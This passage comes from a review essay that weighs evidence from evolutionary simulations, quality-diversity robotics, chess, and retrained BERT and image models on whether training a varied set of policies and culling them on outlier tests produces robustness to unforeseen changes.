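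The speed with which these populations adapt is evidence about further evolution, not about picking a finished candidate. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* points out that the circuits have to mutate after every change of goal. A population can try many mutants in each generation, whereas a robot may have time for only a few attempts. A circuit that could no longer change after deployment would get half the answers wrong.

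Changing goals don't always produce modular networks. According to *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, they do so only at certain rates of change and only in some types of network. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, simulated hosts had to keep alternating between targets to escape their parasites, and their gene networks did not become more modular under any settings. Modularity can also evolve without changing goals. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) penalized networks for every connection, and the resulting networks were more modular and adapted faster than networks selected only for performance.

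### Learning the rule or memorising the past

*How evolution learns to generalise* (Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues, 2017) argues that evolution fails to prepare organisms for new environments for the same reasons that machine learning models fail on new data. The simulated organism is a simplified insect with four body features, including front wings and a tail, each of which has two useful forms. A network of interacting genes turns an embryo into an adult, whose fitness depends on how well it matches the target for the current environment. There are eight targets, all built from the same features, but the researchers used only three during evolution. They then froze the evolved network, grew 5,000 random embryos and counted the resulting insects. A network that had learned the general rule that the features vary independently would produce all eight targets.

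The outcome depended on how long each environment lasted. When the target changed every two generations, evolution produced one compromise insect that matched none of the three targets exactly but did best on average. When it changed every four million generations, the network learned only the first target. With a change every 40,000 generations, the network learned all three and occasionally produced three more that it had never encountered. It did not produce all eight at any rate of change.

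With a change every 20,000 generations, the network's output kept getting closer to the three past targets. Its match to the full set of eight improved at first and then got worse, because evolution had begun to memorise the particular insects it had encountered. This is overfitting, and engineers have standard remedies for it. One is regularisation, which subtracts a penalty for complexity from a model's score. Kouvaris and colleagues did the same to fitness:

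fitness = b − λc,

where b measures how well the adult matches the target, c is the cost of the connections between genes, and λ sets how much that cost matters. They tried two versions of c, the average absolute strength of the connections and the average square of their strength.

If insects with a tail also happened to need antennae in all three past environments, linking the two traits would give a small advantage at the time but make it harder to produce an insect with only one of them. Before averaging, removing an accidental link of strength 0.1 lowers the absolute penalty by 0.1 but the squared penalty by only 0.01. Weakening a strong connection from 1 to 0.9 lowers the absolute penalty by 0.1 and the squared penalty by 0.19. The squared penalty therefore mainly restrains strong connections, while the absolute penalty also removes weak ones whose benefit is smaller than the penalty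 they add.

In the simulation, the squared penalty stopped the overfitting, but the network still did not produce all eight insects. Random noise in the targets, another standard remedy, delayed overfitting without preventing it. With the absolute penalty, the network produced all eight, including one it could not produce under the other conditions. This penalty worked over a range of λ values, but when it was too large the network learned nothing. When the embryos evolved towards each of the eight targets with the gene network held fixed, those with the sparse network adapted fastest.

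These results are evidence about coverage, in the sense of which insects a network can produce, and about adaptation, but they did not depend on a diverse set of candidates. Kouvaris and colleagues represented the whole population by one average genotype, which changed whenever a mutation improved its fitness. A preference for simple networks helped instead, and a developer who uses anticipate-and-train can apply the same preference. It also suited the problem, because the researchers had built the targets from independent features. They acknowledge that success here is no more guaranteed for evolution than for machine learning.

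### Random extinctions

Survival in these experiments depended on doing well at some goal, but Lehman and Miikkulainen (2015), in *Extinction Events Can Accelerate Evolution*, investigated a filter that ignores performance. They let simulated organisms spread over a large grid of niches, each with room for only a few individuals. Every so often, they chose five occupied niches at random and killed every organism outside them.

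The study tested whether extinctions would increase evolvability, defined as a lineage's capacity to produce new traits. In its abstract model, an organism's evolvability is the probability that its offspring will move to a neighbouring niche. Offspring inherit this probability with occasional small changes. Without extinctions, average evolvability rose until the grid of niches was full, after about 2,000 generations, then levelled off. With extinctions it kept rising, and it rose higher when extinctions were more frequent.

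Random destruction can favour evolvable lineages because they occupy more niches. Suppose 400 niches are full, with a fast-spreading lineage in 200 of them and a slow one in 20. If five niches survive at random, the fast lineage has a 97% chance of surviving and the slow lineage has a 23% chance. The survivors then spread into the emptied niches, which again favours lineages that spread fast.

Lehman and Miikkulainen repeated the experiment with neural networks that controlled a wheeled robot in a maze and a two-legged walker. A robot's niche was the place where it ended up. They measured a network's evolvability by making 200 mutated copies and counting the different niches these reached. Extinctions every 300, 600 or 900 generations all raised average evolvability compared with no extinctions. Extinctions never made performance significantly worse, but only the 600-generation interval made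 it significantly better in both tasks. The best walker from the runs with extinctions every 300 generations went almost twice as far as the best from the runs without extinctions, though the best result of 60 runs depends partly on luck.

This is very different from culling on outlier tests, because the benefit comes from what the survivors' descendants do afterwards. Deleting finished policies at random would not, on average, raise the proportion of robust ones, and it would reduce coverage. Evolvability also doesn't help a policy that stops changing once deployed. The experiment is relevant to a developer who keeps mutating and retraining candidates between culls, but it doesn't directly answer any of the three questions. The paper also notes that real extinctions are probably selective, even if nobody can predict what they will select for.

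### Tests that nobody wrote

Some simulations produce their own tests, so nobody has to think of each one in advance. POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), which Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2019, evolves obstacle courses together with the simulated two-legged walkers that must cross them. It begins with an easy course and one walker, then makes altered copies of existing courses, such as ones with a wider gap or a taller stump. It keeps the copies that are neither too easy nor too hard for its current walkers, and favours those that differ from earlier courses.

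Each walker trains on its own course, but POET periodically tests it on the others. If it does better on another course than the walker training there, it replaces that walker and continues training on that course. Wang and colleagues found that these transfers were essential for solving the hardest courses. POET also solved some courses that walkers could not learn to complete by training on them alone from the beginning.

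A transfer resembles an outlier test, since it can put a walker on a course it has never practised on. Successful transfers are evidence about coverage because they show that a varied set can contain a better candidate for a course than the walker that trained there. But POET soon trains the transferred walker on its new course, so the transfers do not show whether passing one test predicts passing another. The designers also decide what a course can contain, so a generator that can vary only gaps, stumps, steps and rough ground will never produce ice.

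*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring carry-over. It uses Core War, a 1984 programming game in which small programs called warriors share a computer's memory and try to make each other crash. Some warriors scatter instructions that kill any program that runs them, others copy themselves throughout memory, and others search for the enemy before striking. Small changes to a warrior's code can completely change the result of a battle.

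Digital Red Queen starts with one warrior and evolves a second to defeat it, then a third to defeat both, and so on. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes and modifies the warriors' code. Within each round, MAP-Elites groups warriors by how many processes they start and how much memory they use, and keeps the best in each group. The opponents therefore grow in number and variety without anyone designing them.

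As a baseline, the researchers evolved one warrior against each of 294 warriors written by people, with no further rounds. Of these 294 opponents, 283 (96%) lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior, but the average evolved warrior beat or tied only 28% of them. The set as a whole therefore covered many more opponents than a typical member did, although the 96% figure overstates how well the set would cover new opponents, because it included a warrior evolved against each opponent tested.

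The researchers then started 96 runs from different human-written warriors and continued for many rounds. To measure how general each champion was, they matched it against 317 human-written warriors and calculated the share it beat or tied. This share rose on average over the rounds, even when new warriors had to beat only the latest champion. The researchers' example of a strong warrior beat 254 of the 317 and tied 14, though the typical champion was probably weaker. The language model may have read some of these published warriors in training, but it can't have learned much from them, because the warriors it wrote without evolution beat only 1.7% of human-written ones.

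The warriors' success against one set of opponents carried over to opponents they had never faced, though all the opponents played the same game by the same rules. Every champion had evolved specifically to beat its predecessors, so the tests were used for training rather than culling. The result supports the argument that training on a test can produce more good candidates, but it doesn't show whether the same tests could have picked out general warriors from a fixed set. To find out, someone could take the 294 specialists, keep those that do well against opponents that scatter deadly instructions, and check whether this group does better against opponents that copy themselves than a random selection of the same size does.

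As the warriors became more general, their results against each human-written opponent became more alike across the 96 runs, though their code stayed as varied as before. The researchers could detect this weak convergence only by combining many runs. Some of it may reflect improvement, since warriors that beat almost every opponent will have similar results. Even so, it is a warning for a developer who hopes to deploy several robust candidates at once, because candidates that have survived the same kind of competition may lose to the same opponents.

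Variety within each round helped the search find stronger warriors. When Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues made all the warriors compete for a single place instead of keeping the best of each type, the search found weaker ones, especially in later rounds. But they measured strength against the opponents that the warriors were evolving to beat, so the comparison doesn't show whether variety also makes warriors more robust to new opponents.

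### A swarm of mutated models

Kruijssen (2026), in *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution*, claims that diversity directly helps when conditions change. He studies models that make predictions from data whose underlying pattern occasionally jumps without warning. He adds random mutations to the parameters of trained models and lets these accumulate, so the models become more different from one another. Each mutation usually makes a model slightly worse at the current task, but after a jump one of the mutated models may happen to be close to the new solution.

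The paper warrants some caution because Kruijssen works for the Allora Foundation and the paper appeared in Allora's own journal in September 2026. Allora develops a network that combines predictions from many models, so it has an interest in showing that a swarm does better than a single model.

Kruijssen proves that, just after a jump, the best member of the swarm has a smaller error on average than the original model. Its difference from the best possible prediction shrinks towards zero as the swarm grows. Much of this follows from his setup. The original model stays in the swarm, so the best member can never be worse than the original, and with enough random variation another member will sometimes be better.

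This result concerns coverage, meaning how close the swarm's best member is to the correct value. Suppose the correct value of a parameter jumps from 5 to 7, while the original model stays at 5 and four mutated ones are at 3.4, 4.4, 5.6 and 6.6. The best of them is off by only 0.4, compared with 2 for the original. But nobody knows yet which model is best, and the average of all five is still 5. The swarm gains an advantage only when new data show which members are accurate. Kruijssen proposes to weight the models by their recent accuracy, which turns the problem into one of adaptation. He also proves that any method that relies only on past data keeps losing accuracy at unpredictable jumps. The weighted swarm is such a method, so the same limit applies to it, although it may recover faster.

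Coverage also becomes much harder with more parameters. If a mutated model has a one in ten chance of landing close enough to the new value of one parameter, its chance of doing so for 20 parameters at once is one in 10^20. Kruijssen acknowledges that the number of parameters matters and that his guarantee holds only in the limit.

Kruijssen's experiments use linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship, on artificial data. He reports that the mutated swarm supplied the best model after about 80% of the changes. This figure means little without a fair comparison. For example, if an original model and four mutated copies were equally likely to be best, a copy would be best 80% of the time by chance.

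Showing that diversity improves the swarm's predictions would require scoring its combined prediction instead of its best member. The combined prediction would have to beat both an equally large swarm without mutations and a single model that retrains quickly on the newest data, all with the same computing budget. The mutation rate should be fixed beforehand, because the method works best when that rate matches the speed at which the data drift, which a developer won't know in advance. If the mutated swarm still won on real data, in tests by people with no stake in Allora, that would be good evidence on adaptation but not on carry-over, since the swarm chooses its models using data from the new situation.

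## Evidence from game-playing and robot control

Robots and games make it easy to test diversify-and-filter because every attempt produces a score and researchers can disable a robot's leg or add a wall after training. In most of these experiments, the agent tries its policies in the changed environment and keeps the one that works best, so the results are evidence about coverage and adaptation. One paper also contains enough detail for a rough check of carry-over, although the experiment wasn't designed for that.

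### Five policies, three robots and three kinds of trouble

Kumar and colleagues tested SMERL, their method for training several recognisably different policies, on three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, the two-legged Walker2d and the one-legged Hopper. HalfCheetah had to reach a goal a short distance ahead, and the other two had to run at a set speed. After training, the researchers disturbed the robots by putting an obstacle in the path, pushing one joint for a few time steps near the start, or disabling some of the motors for up to 100 steps, which is half of an attempt for Walker2d and Hopper. They increased each disturbance until every method failed on most of the tests.

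Each robot had five SMERL policies. In every changed environment, each policy got one attempt, and the researchers ran the best one five more times and averaged the results. They did all this for three training runs with different random seeds. They compared SMERL with:

- an ordinary agent with one policy;
- an ordinary agent with five policies and no reward for making them different;
- an agent that always gets the diversity bonus on top of the task reward, however badly it is doing the task;
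- adversarial training, in which one policy learns while a second network pushes its torso and feet.

The agent with five ordinary policies is the most useful comparison because, like SMERL, it gets five attempts and can choose among them. It did better than the single policy in every type of test except HalfCheetah with an obstacle, so some of the benefit comes from having several policies to try. SMERL did at least as well as the five ordinary policies on all three robots and all three disturbances, and often better, which suggests that making the policies different also helps.

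SMERL did not always perform best. The agent that simply added the two rewards did better on Walker2d with failed motors, and somewhat better on Walker2d with obstacles. The results also come from only three training runs, and the bands on the charts cover half a standard deviation on either side of the average, so two bands can be separate even when the individual runs overlap.

Adversarial training, a form of anticipate-and-train, produced a policy that was more robust than the ordinary single policy to pushes and failed motors but less robust to obstacles, despite having five times as many training steps. The second network had only ever pushed the robot, so the weakness with obstacles looks like the brittleness that Lehman and colleagues expect from optimising hard against an incomplete picture of what could happen. But Kumar and colleagues used a different learning algorithm for the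 other agents, which may explain some of the difference. The adversarially trained policy also had no alternatives to try in the changed environment.

Kumar and colleagues checked whether SMERL fails where their theory predicts. For each strength of push on Walker2d, they measured how much return the best policy for that push would lose in the undisturbed training environment. The greater this loss, the worse SMERL did. This fits the theory, which covers only changes for which the best policy is also nearly optimal in training. However, stronger pushes are also harder for any method.

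Trying each policy once was often enough to find a good one. But the agent always chose its policy in the same environment where the researchers then scored it, so these results are evidence that the agent can adapt to an environment, not that a policy chosen in one environment will work in another.

### What a cull would have done

Kumar and colleagues also published the score of every policy from one training run per robot, under obstacles and pushes of several strengths. They used these scores to show that no single policy is best everywhere. The scores can also show what would have happened if a developer had culled the policies after one test and relied on the survivors in the next. Kumar and colleagues do not draw such conclusions, so what follows is a separate reading of their data.

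On HalfCheetah, policy 1 did best under a push of 300 but came fourth of five at 500. Policy 3 was best at 500 and 700 but worst at 900. Bad results were more consistent, with policy 4 coming last at 300, 500 and 700. On this robot, discarding the worst policy would have carried over better to other push strengths than keeping the best.

The pattern does not hold on the other two robots. On Walker2d, policy 4 was the worst at a push of 30, second best at 50 and the best at 90. On Hopper, policy 3 was the worst at every strength up to 50 and second best at 70 and 90, while policy 1 went from best to worst. The next table shows what happens if a developer tests the policies at a push of 300 on HalfCheetah, or 30 on the other two robots, and then applies one of two rules. It gives the average score of the remaining policies under stronger pushes, and higher is better.

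| Robot and later push | All five policies | Without the worst | Only the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 500 | −709 | −588 | −869 |
| HalfCheetah, 700 | −1,088 | −920 | −1,047 |
| HalfCheetah, 900 | −1,292 | −1,299 | −1,249 |
| Walker2d, 50 | 406 | 343 | 788 |
| Walker2d, 70 | 215 | 256 | 475 |
| Walker2d, 90 | 46 | 27 | 35 |
| Hopper, 50 | 628 | 635 | 668 |
| Hopper, 70 | 564 | 551 | 376 |
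| Hopper, 90 | 522 | 495 | 191 |

Discarding the worst policy raised the average in four of the nine cases and lowered it in the rest, while keeping only the best raised it in five and lowered it in four. Both rules were about as likely to hurt as to help, and keeping only the best was sometimes a serious mistake. On Hopper, it would have left the developer with a policy that scored 191 under the strongest push, when four of the original five scored at least 547.

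A stronger push is still the same kind of problem as a weaker one. The nearest thing to an unrelated test in these figures is to cull policies on obstacles and then test the rest on pushes. Averaging each policy's scores over the five obstacle heights, and separately over the five push strengths, gives a ranking for each test. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the policy that was worst with obstacles came second of five under pushes. On Hopper, it came last again. The policies that were best with obstacles came third, third and fourth under pushes. Choosing a policy by the obstacle test would have worked no better than choosing at random.

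Five policies per robot are far too few to prove that carry-over is absent, and the individual scores seem noisy. HalfCheetah's policy 3, for example, scored better with a low obstacle (−79) than with nothing in its way (−133). HalfCheetah's differences under obstacles were also small, so that test may not have separated good policies from bad ones. SMERL may also be a poor source of candidates for a cull, since its bonus doesn't reward noticing trouble and responding to it. The analysis would be worth repeating on a few hundred policies. Even so, Lehman and colleagues suggest SMERL for finding candidates, and these results show no sign of the carry-over that their proposal depends on.

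### More policies and more trials

In *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022) gave their agent a larger set of policies to choose from, training ten to make a simulated two-legged robot stand or walk. Then they changed the robot's body or the physics of its surroundings, or made two of its joints stop responding at regular intervals. In each new condition, they ran every policy ten times, picked the best and ran it 40 more times, which removed the selection error in its first score. They repeated the experiment with 20 training runs and chose their settings using only results from the unchanged environment, whereas Kumar and colleagues had used an obstacle to help choose SMERL's settings.

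Under small changes, the chosen policy did about as well as a single ordinarily trained policy. Under large ones, it earned 1.5 to 2 times as much reward. A ratio like this can make a poor result look good. If an injury cuts the ordinary policy's reward from 900 to 100, a policy that earns 200 has doubled the reward, but the agent may still be lying on the ground. The ratio also includes any gain from having ten policies to try, even similar ones, because the ordinary policy had no alternatives. Zahavy and colleagues found that a version of SMERL needed more tuning to work well, but they explicitly decline to claim that DOMiNO is better than earlier methods.

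In *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery*, Chalumeau, Boige and colleagues (2022) aimed for a fair comparison between four quality-diversity methods, including MAP-Elites, and four skill-discovery methods. Like SMERL, the skill-discovery methods use reinforcement learning to train a set of recognisably different policies. The researchers gave every method two hours on one graphics processor for each task. They then changed the strength of gravity or weakened or strengthened one of the robot's legs.

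When gravity or leg strength changed by less than half, quality-diversity and skill-discovery methods did about equally well, except that quality-diversity methods relying only on random mutation did worse. Under larger changes, quality-diversity did better. With gravity at a quarter of its normal strength, the best policy from PGA-MAP-Elites, a quality-diversity method, lost at most 40% of its performance, while the skill-discovery methods lost at least 60%. A quality-diversity method came first in 10 of the 12 most extreme conditions.

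This is evidence on coverage rather than adaptation, because the researchers ran every policy in a collection 100 times in the changed environment before picking the best. A full collection held 1,024 policies, so finding the best one could take about 100,000 attempts, far too many for a damaged robot. Some of the advantage may also come from the size of the collections, since skill-discovery methods become unstable when learning that many policies at once and so offered fewer policies that might work. Equal computing time also didn't mean equal experience, because quality-diversity methods typically need many more simulated steps.

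In another test by Chalumeau and colleagues, a new controller learned to switch between a collection's policies every ten time steps so that HalfCheetah could jump over a row of hurdles. After 200 million steps of practice, it could consistently clear several hurdles in a row with only two of the eight collections. One came from PGA-MAP-Elites and the other from a method that adds the diversity bonus to the task reward without SMERL's threshold. Neither SMERL version supplied policies that worked. Because the controller trained on the hurdles, the test measures how useful the policies are as components for learning a new task, and gives little evidence of how well finished policies cope with unfamiliar conditions.

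### Does more measured variety help?

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis's results for a simulated two-legged walker suggest that more variety may not mean more robustness. The table's second column estimates how many distinct behaviours each collection contained. The last two columns summarise how well each collection's best policy did across the full range of changes in friction or mass, and higher is better.

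| Collection | Distinct behaviours | Changed friction | Changed mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoQD | 12.2 | 1,430 | 296 |
| Aurora | 2.9 | 1,309 | 261 |
| LSTM-Aurora | 3.4 | 1,226 | 272 |
| DvD-ES | 1.1 | 1,204 | 114 |
| SMERL | 5.5 | 496 | 71 |
| Hand-chosen descriptors | 1.6 | 30 | 13 |

AutoQD, Hedayatian and Nikolaidis's own method, had the most variety and the best results. Among the other methods, variety and results were much less closely linked. DvD-ES, which trains a small population for reward and diversity together, produced policies that all behaved in nearly the same way, but the best of them handled changes in friction far better than the best of SMERL's five or so distinct behaviours. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis's combined score for quality and variety implies that the average DvD-ES policy was also much better at the original task than the average SMERL policy. On this robot,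 a few nearly identical good policies were more useful on slippery or sticky ground than a varied set of mediocre ones. Variety may have helped more when the mass changed, since all three collections with learned descriptors then did at least twice as well as DvD-ES.

Quality-diversity search with descriptors that people had chosen for this robot gave the worst results. Its policies were weak and similar to one another even before anything changed, so a method called "quality-diversity" doesn't guarantee either quality or diversity. For the same reason, the result doesn't show that such descriptors always work badly. The comparison covers only one robot, and SMERL's results depend heavily on settings that suit some tasks better than others.

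Zuo and colleagues tested a fixed collection of policies by requesting a certain speed and amount of foot contact. The agent could try one backup if its first choice failed. On Hopper, their collection met every request, while versions of the method with one component removed met between 71% and 81%. Single policies from ordinary training could meet only requests close to their usual gait. But each request specified where in the collection to look, whereas a robot with a broken leg has to find a suitable gait by experiment.

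### A robot that loses a leg

In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Antoine Cully, Jeff Clune, Danesh Tarapore and Jean-Baptiste Mouret showed that a real robot can search a very large collection of gaits in a few attempts. Before damaging their six-legged robot, they ran MAP-Elites on a simulation of the intact robot and stored about 13,000 gaits in a map, arranged by the share of time that each foot touches the ground. They also recorded each gait's speed in simulation. They then damaged the physical robot in five ways, which included damaged, broken and missing legs. The robot didn't diagnose the damage, and nobody had prepared a plan for it.

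*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) gives a short account of the search. The robot tries a gait that the map predicts will be fast, measures its real speed, and uses the result to correct the predictions for other gaits. After one trial, leaving out measurement noise, the corrected prediction for a gait x is

predicted(x) = map(x) + s(x, x₁) · (measured(x₁) − map(x₁)),

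where x₁ is the gait the robot has just tried and s is the similarity between the two gaits, from 0 to 1.

Suppose, with invented speeds, that the map predicts 30 centimetres per second for the first gait but the injured robot manages only 5, so the prediction was 25 too high. A second gait has a similarity of 0.8 to the first and an original prediction of 28, so its new prediction is 28 − 0.8 × 25, or 8. A third gait uses the feet quite differently, with a similarity of 0.1 and an original prediction of 24. Its new prediction is 21.5, so the robot tries it next. One bad attempt has lowered the predictions for a region of similar gaits on the map. The search also somewhat favours gaits whose speed is still uncertain, and it stops when the robot finds a gait nearly as fast as the best remaining prediction.

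With this method, the damaged robot found a working gait in less than two minutes. Cully and colleagues also succeeded with a robotic arm whose joints they had broken in 14 ways. This is some of the best evidence on coverage and adaptation, because the robots were physical and the search was short enough to be practical. The map of gaits came from an intact robot, so it included the useful ones only because the researchers had kept thousands of slower alternatives. Measuring foot contact also helps with this kind of injury, since some of the stored gaits will hardly use the injured leg.

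But the robot filtered its gaits after the injury, using trials with the injured leg. Culling the map beforehand might have done harm. Suppose the developer had removed the left front leg in a test and kept only the gaits that still worked. Those gaits would tend to put little weight on that leg and more on the other five. If the right rear leg later broke, the developer might already have thrown away the gaits that would have helped. With a broad map and a good search, the developer doesn't have to guess which leg will fail.

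In 2018, Konstantinos Chatzilygeroudis, Vassilis Vassiliades and Mouret adapted this search so that the robot no longer has to return to a starting position between trials. Their method, Reset-free Trial and Error, lets the robot keep learning while it walks towards a series of targets, and it accounts for obstacles when choosing the next movement. In tests on a real six-legged robot and two simulated robots, with injuries such as a missing leg or a faulty motor, the robots recovered most of their ability to move. As in the earlier work, the method starts from a map of an intact robot's movements and assumes that some of the good ones will still work after damage.

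### A team of chess players

In *Diversifying AI* (2023), Tom Zahavy, who led the work on DOMiNO, and colleagues applied a similar idea to chess. They started with AlphaZero, a program that learned the game by playing against itself, and trained a team of players inside one network. As in SMERL, a label selects the player, and training rewards the players for being different. The trained players tended to use different openings and pawn structures, and they castled at different times.

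Suppose three players each solve two of ten puzzles, and no two of them solve the same one. The team could solve six if a referee who knows the answers chose which player to use for each puzzle. If the team instead chose players at random, it would solve two on average, no better than any one player. Having several players raises the possible score from two to six, but the team's actual score depends on how well it chooses among them.

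The researchers measured the team's puzzle-solving in two ways. The first, coverage, counted a puzzle as solved if any player found the answer. The second, which they call sub-additive planning, required the team to choose one player's answer using the results of each player's own search through possible moves. The team beat ordinary AlphaZero on both measures, and as a group it solved about twice as many hard puzzles. In full games, different players were strongest in different openings. Choosing a player for each opening improved the team's rating by about 50 Elo points over AlphaZero, equivalent to scoring about 57% against it instead of 50%. The diverse team also did better than a more uniform one, so the gain didn't come only from the number of players.

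In chess, the gain from choosing well relies on a perfect simulator of the new situation, which robots often lack. A chess program knows the rules exactly, so each player on the team can explore the consequences of a move before anyone makes it. A robot that has lost a leg has a simulator of a robot with six legs, and a self-driving car on an unfamiliar surface doesn't know how the surface behaves, so both need real attempts to choose well.

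Some of the puzzles were far from anything in AlphaZero's experience, including strange positions devised by the physicist Roger Penrose. The researchers suggest that a varied team copes better with such positions because its players have practised on different kinds of games. If so, diversity helps partly by widening the training. Training on the unusual positions themselves does this more directly, and if someone can foresee them, few methods are likely to work better. *Quanta Magazine* reported in 2023 that ordinary AlphaZero could solve nearly all of the Penrose positions after playing practice games that started from them. The team, however, solved more of them than ordinary AlphaZero when neither had that practice.

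### One policy trained on wide variation

Anticipate-and-train has had some impressive successes in robotics, which make it the strongest competitor to a collection of policies. In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube in simulations that varied the cube's size, the friction and many other properties over an ever wider range. The researchers then put a rubber glove on the real hand, tied some of its fingers together and prodded the cube. The hand could still make most of the required movements, though less reliably than usual. None of these disturbances were in the training, so learning to cope with one kind of variation carried over to others. The network had a memory, which let it adjust to the physics it encountered.

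Rapid Motor Adaptation, which Ashish Kumar, Zipeng Fu, Deepak Pathak and Jitendra Malik introduced in 2021, makes this adjustment explicit. A four-legged robot learns to walk in simulations with different ground, loads and motor strengths. A second network learns to estimate the current conditions from the robot's recent movements, and the walking policy uses that estimate. The real robot adjusts within a fraction of a second, often soon enough to avoid falling. A robot with a collection of fixed gaits can't adjust this quickly, because it has to try a gait for a while to find out that it is bad.

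LocoFormer, which Min Liu, Pathak and Ananye Agarwal presented in 2025, is a single policy that controls many different robots. They trained it on large numbers of automatically generated robots with legs or wheels, and varied the physics aggressively. Its memory is long enough to span several attempts. It worked on robots that had not appeared in training, and coped with added weight and failed motors. In extreme cases it fell at first and then did better on later attempts. LocoFormer also adapts, but it does so by changing one policy's behaviour instead of choosing from a set of fixed policies.

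These systems rely on much more foresight from their designers than the six-legged robot did. Training a policy on thousands of differently shaped robots with motors of different strengths already includes something like a failed motor, whereas Cully and colleagues' map contained nothing about damage. So the success of broad training doesn't show that it would work better for a change its designers had left out, although the robot hand with a glove is an encouraging example.

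Broad training can also take far more computation. OpenAI estimated that its robot hand had accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience, whereas Kumar and colleagues trained each SMERL agent in six hours or less on a single graphics processor. The tasks are too different for these figures to show which approach is more efficient. Chalumeau and colleagues gave eight methods equal time, but all eight produce diverse collections, so the comparison did not test broad training. They also point out that training on a wide range of conditions makes the problem harder and can lower performance in normal ones. The SMERL experiments offer a more direct comparison, with adversarial training, but the adversarially trained agents got more training than SMERL and fewer attempts in the changed environment.

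A fair comparison would give a broadly trained policy and a diverse collection of policies the same computing budget, then test both on changes outside the broadly trained policy's training range. Both would get the same number of attempts, and any falls while choosing a policy would count against the collection. The researchers could also test carry-over by culling several broadly trained policies, which might be better candidates than SMERL's because some may have learned to respond when something goes wrong.

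A developer can combine the two strategies. In 2020, Rituraj Kaushik, Pierre Desreumaux and Mouret built separate collections for different foreseen situations, such as a missing leg or another kind of floor. When the robot doesn't know what has happened to it, their method uses its movements to find which collection gives the best predictions, then uses that collection to choose the next action. In simulation, the method completed two tasks with less trial and error than methods based on a single collection, and the researchers also demonstrated it on a real damaged six-legged robot. Preparing for foreseen situations gave the robot better starting guesses, and when none of them was quite right, it could use the variety within each collection to find alternatives.

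## Evidence from retrained copies of one model

Methods such as SMERL and MAP-Elites produce variety deliberately. A developer can also get variety by training the same network on the same data several times and changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The copies usually get similar scores on an ordinary test, which uses new examples of the same kind as the training data, so a cull would depend on how they differ on unusual data.

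### One hundred copies of BERT

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) further trained 100 copies of the same pre-trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of a small output layer and the order of the training examples.

All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences, and any two of them agreed on 93% of the answers on average. The researchers then tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that McCoy and Linzen had written with Ellie Pavlick to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows from another if it reuses the same words. This often works, but "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply that the doctor paid the actor. On pairs where this shortcut gives the wrong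 answer, the copies scored from 5% to 55%. On the simplest kind, which swaps the subject and object, they scored from 0% to 66%.

The retrained copies covered the range of possible solutions poorly. Even the best copy did barely better on these pairs than guessing, which would score 50%. No copy got more than 4% of the passive sentences right, and the best scores on pairs that expose two other shortcuts were 14% and 24%. Culling would have kept the copies that relied least on one shortcut, but no copy had mastered the grammar. McCoy and colleagues suspect that the copies would have varied more if each had started from a separately pre-trained BERT.

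A developer who culled only on these difficult pairs might keep a useless model. The right answer to every pair is "no", so a model that always answered "no" would get a perfect score. McCoy and colleagues could rule out that their copies were doing this because the copies did well on similar pairs where the right answer is "yes".

The copies seem to have learned two kinds of solution, rather than the same one to different degrees. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that the copies that did relatively well and those that failed lie in separate basins of the loss landscape. A network's weights are its position in this landscape, and its error is its height. Two copies are in separate basins if every simple path between them passes through networks with higher error.

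The small differences between copies on an ordinary test are often mostly luck. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports training BERT 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases. The 15% of copies that did best on one set of ordinary examples were only 0.09% better than average on another. Scores on the second set had a standard deviation (their typical distance from the average) of 0.80%, but the copies' true accuracy had an estimated standard deviation of 0.21%, so real differences accounted for only about 7% of the variance. For a larger BERT, whose training was less stable, the real differences were about 2%, large enough for an ordinary test to at least remove the copies whose training had gone badly.

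### Stress tests of images and medical records

D'Amour and colleagues retrained vision, language and medical systems with different random seeds and ran stress tests on the copies. These tests measure behaviour that an ordinary test misses, and could serve as outlier tests in a cull. In one experiment they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. Accuracy on the ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.

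The copies clearly differed in a way that had not shown up on the ordinary test, but a developer would gain little by choosing among them. If their scores follow a bell curve, the best of 50 would get about 25% of the pixelated images right, about five points above the copies' average. A much larger classifier, first trained on about 300 million other images, averaged 55.5%, about 36 points above the copies' average.

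The medical experiments used fewer copies. Ten copies of a system that detects diabetic eye disease did about equally well on photographs from familiar cameras, but their scores varied more on a type of camera missing from the training data. Two of the copies were nearly the same in how closely their predicted risks matched actual rates of disease for every familiar camera, but they clearly differed for the new one.

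The evidence from a system that classifies skin conditions was weaker. Accuracy on some skin types seemed to vary more between copies than overall accuracy did. But when D'Amour and colleagues checked four skin types, chance was an unlikely explanation for the extra variation in only one. With four checks, one such result is not very surprising.

They also trained 15 versions of a system that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records, with five seeds for each of three network designs. Doctors order extra blood tests for patients who worry them, so a system can learn to predict from the hospital's routine instead of the patient's body. The researchers shifted the times in the records and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell and varied more between versions. Two versions that differed only in seed mostly changed their decisions at different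 points in the patients' records.

### Does passing one stress test predict passing another?

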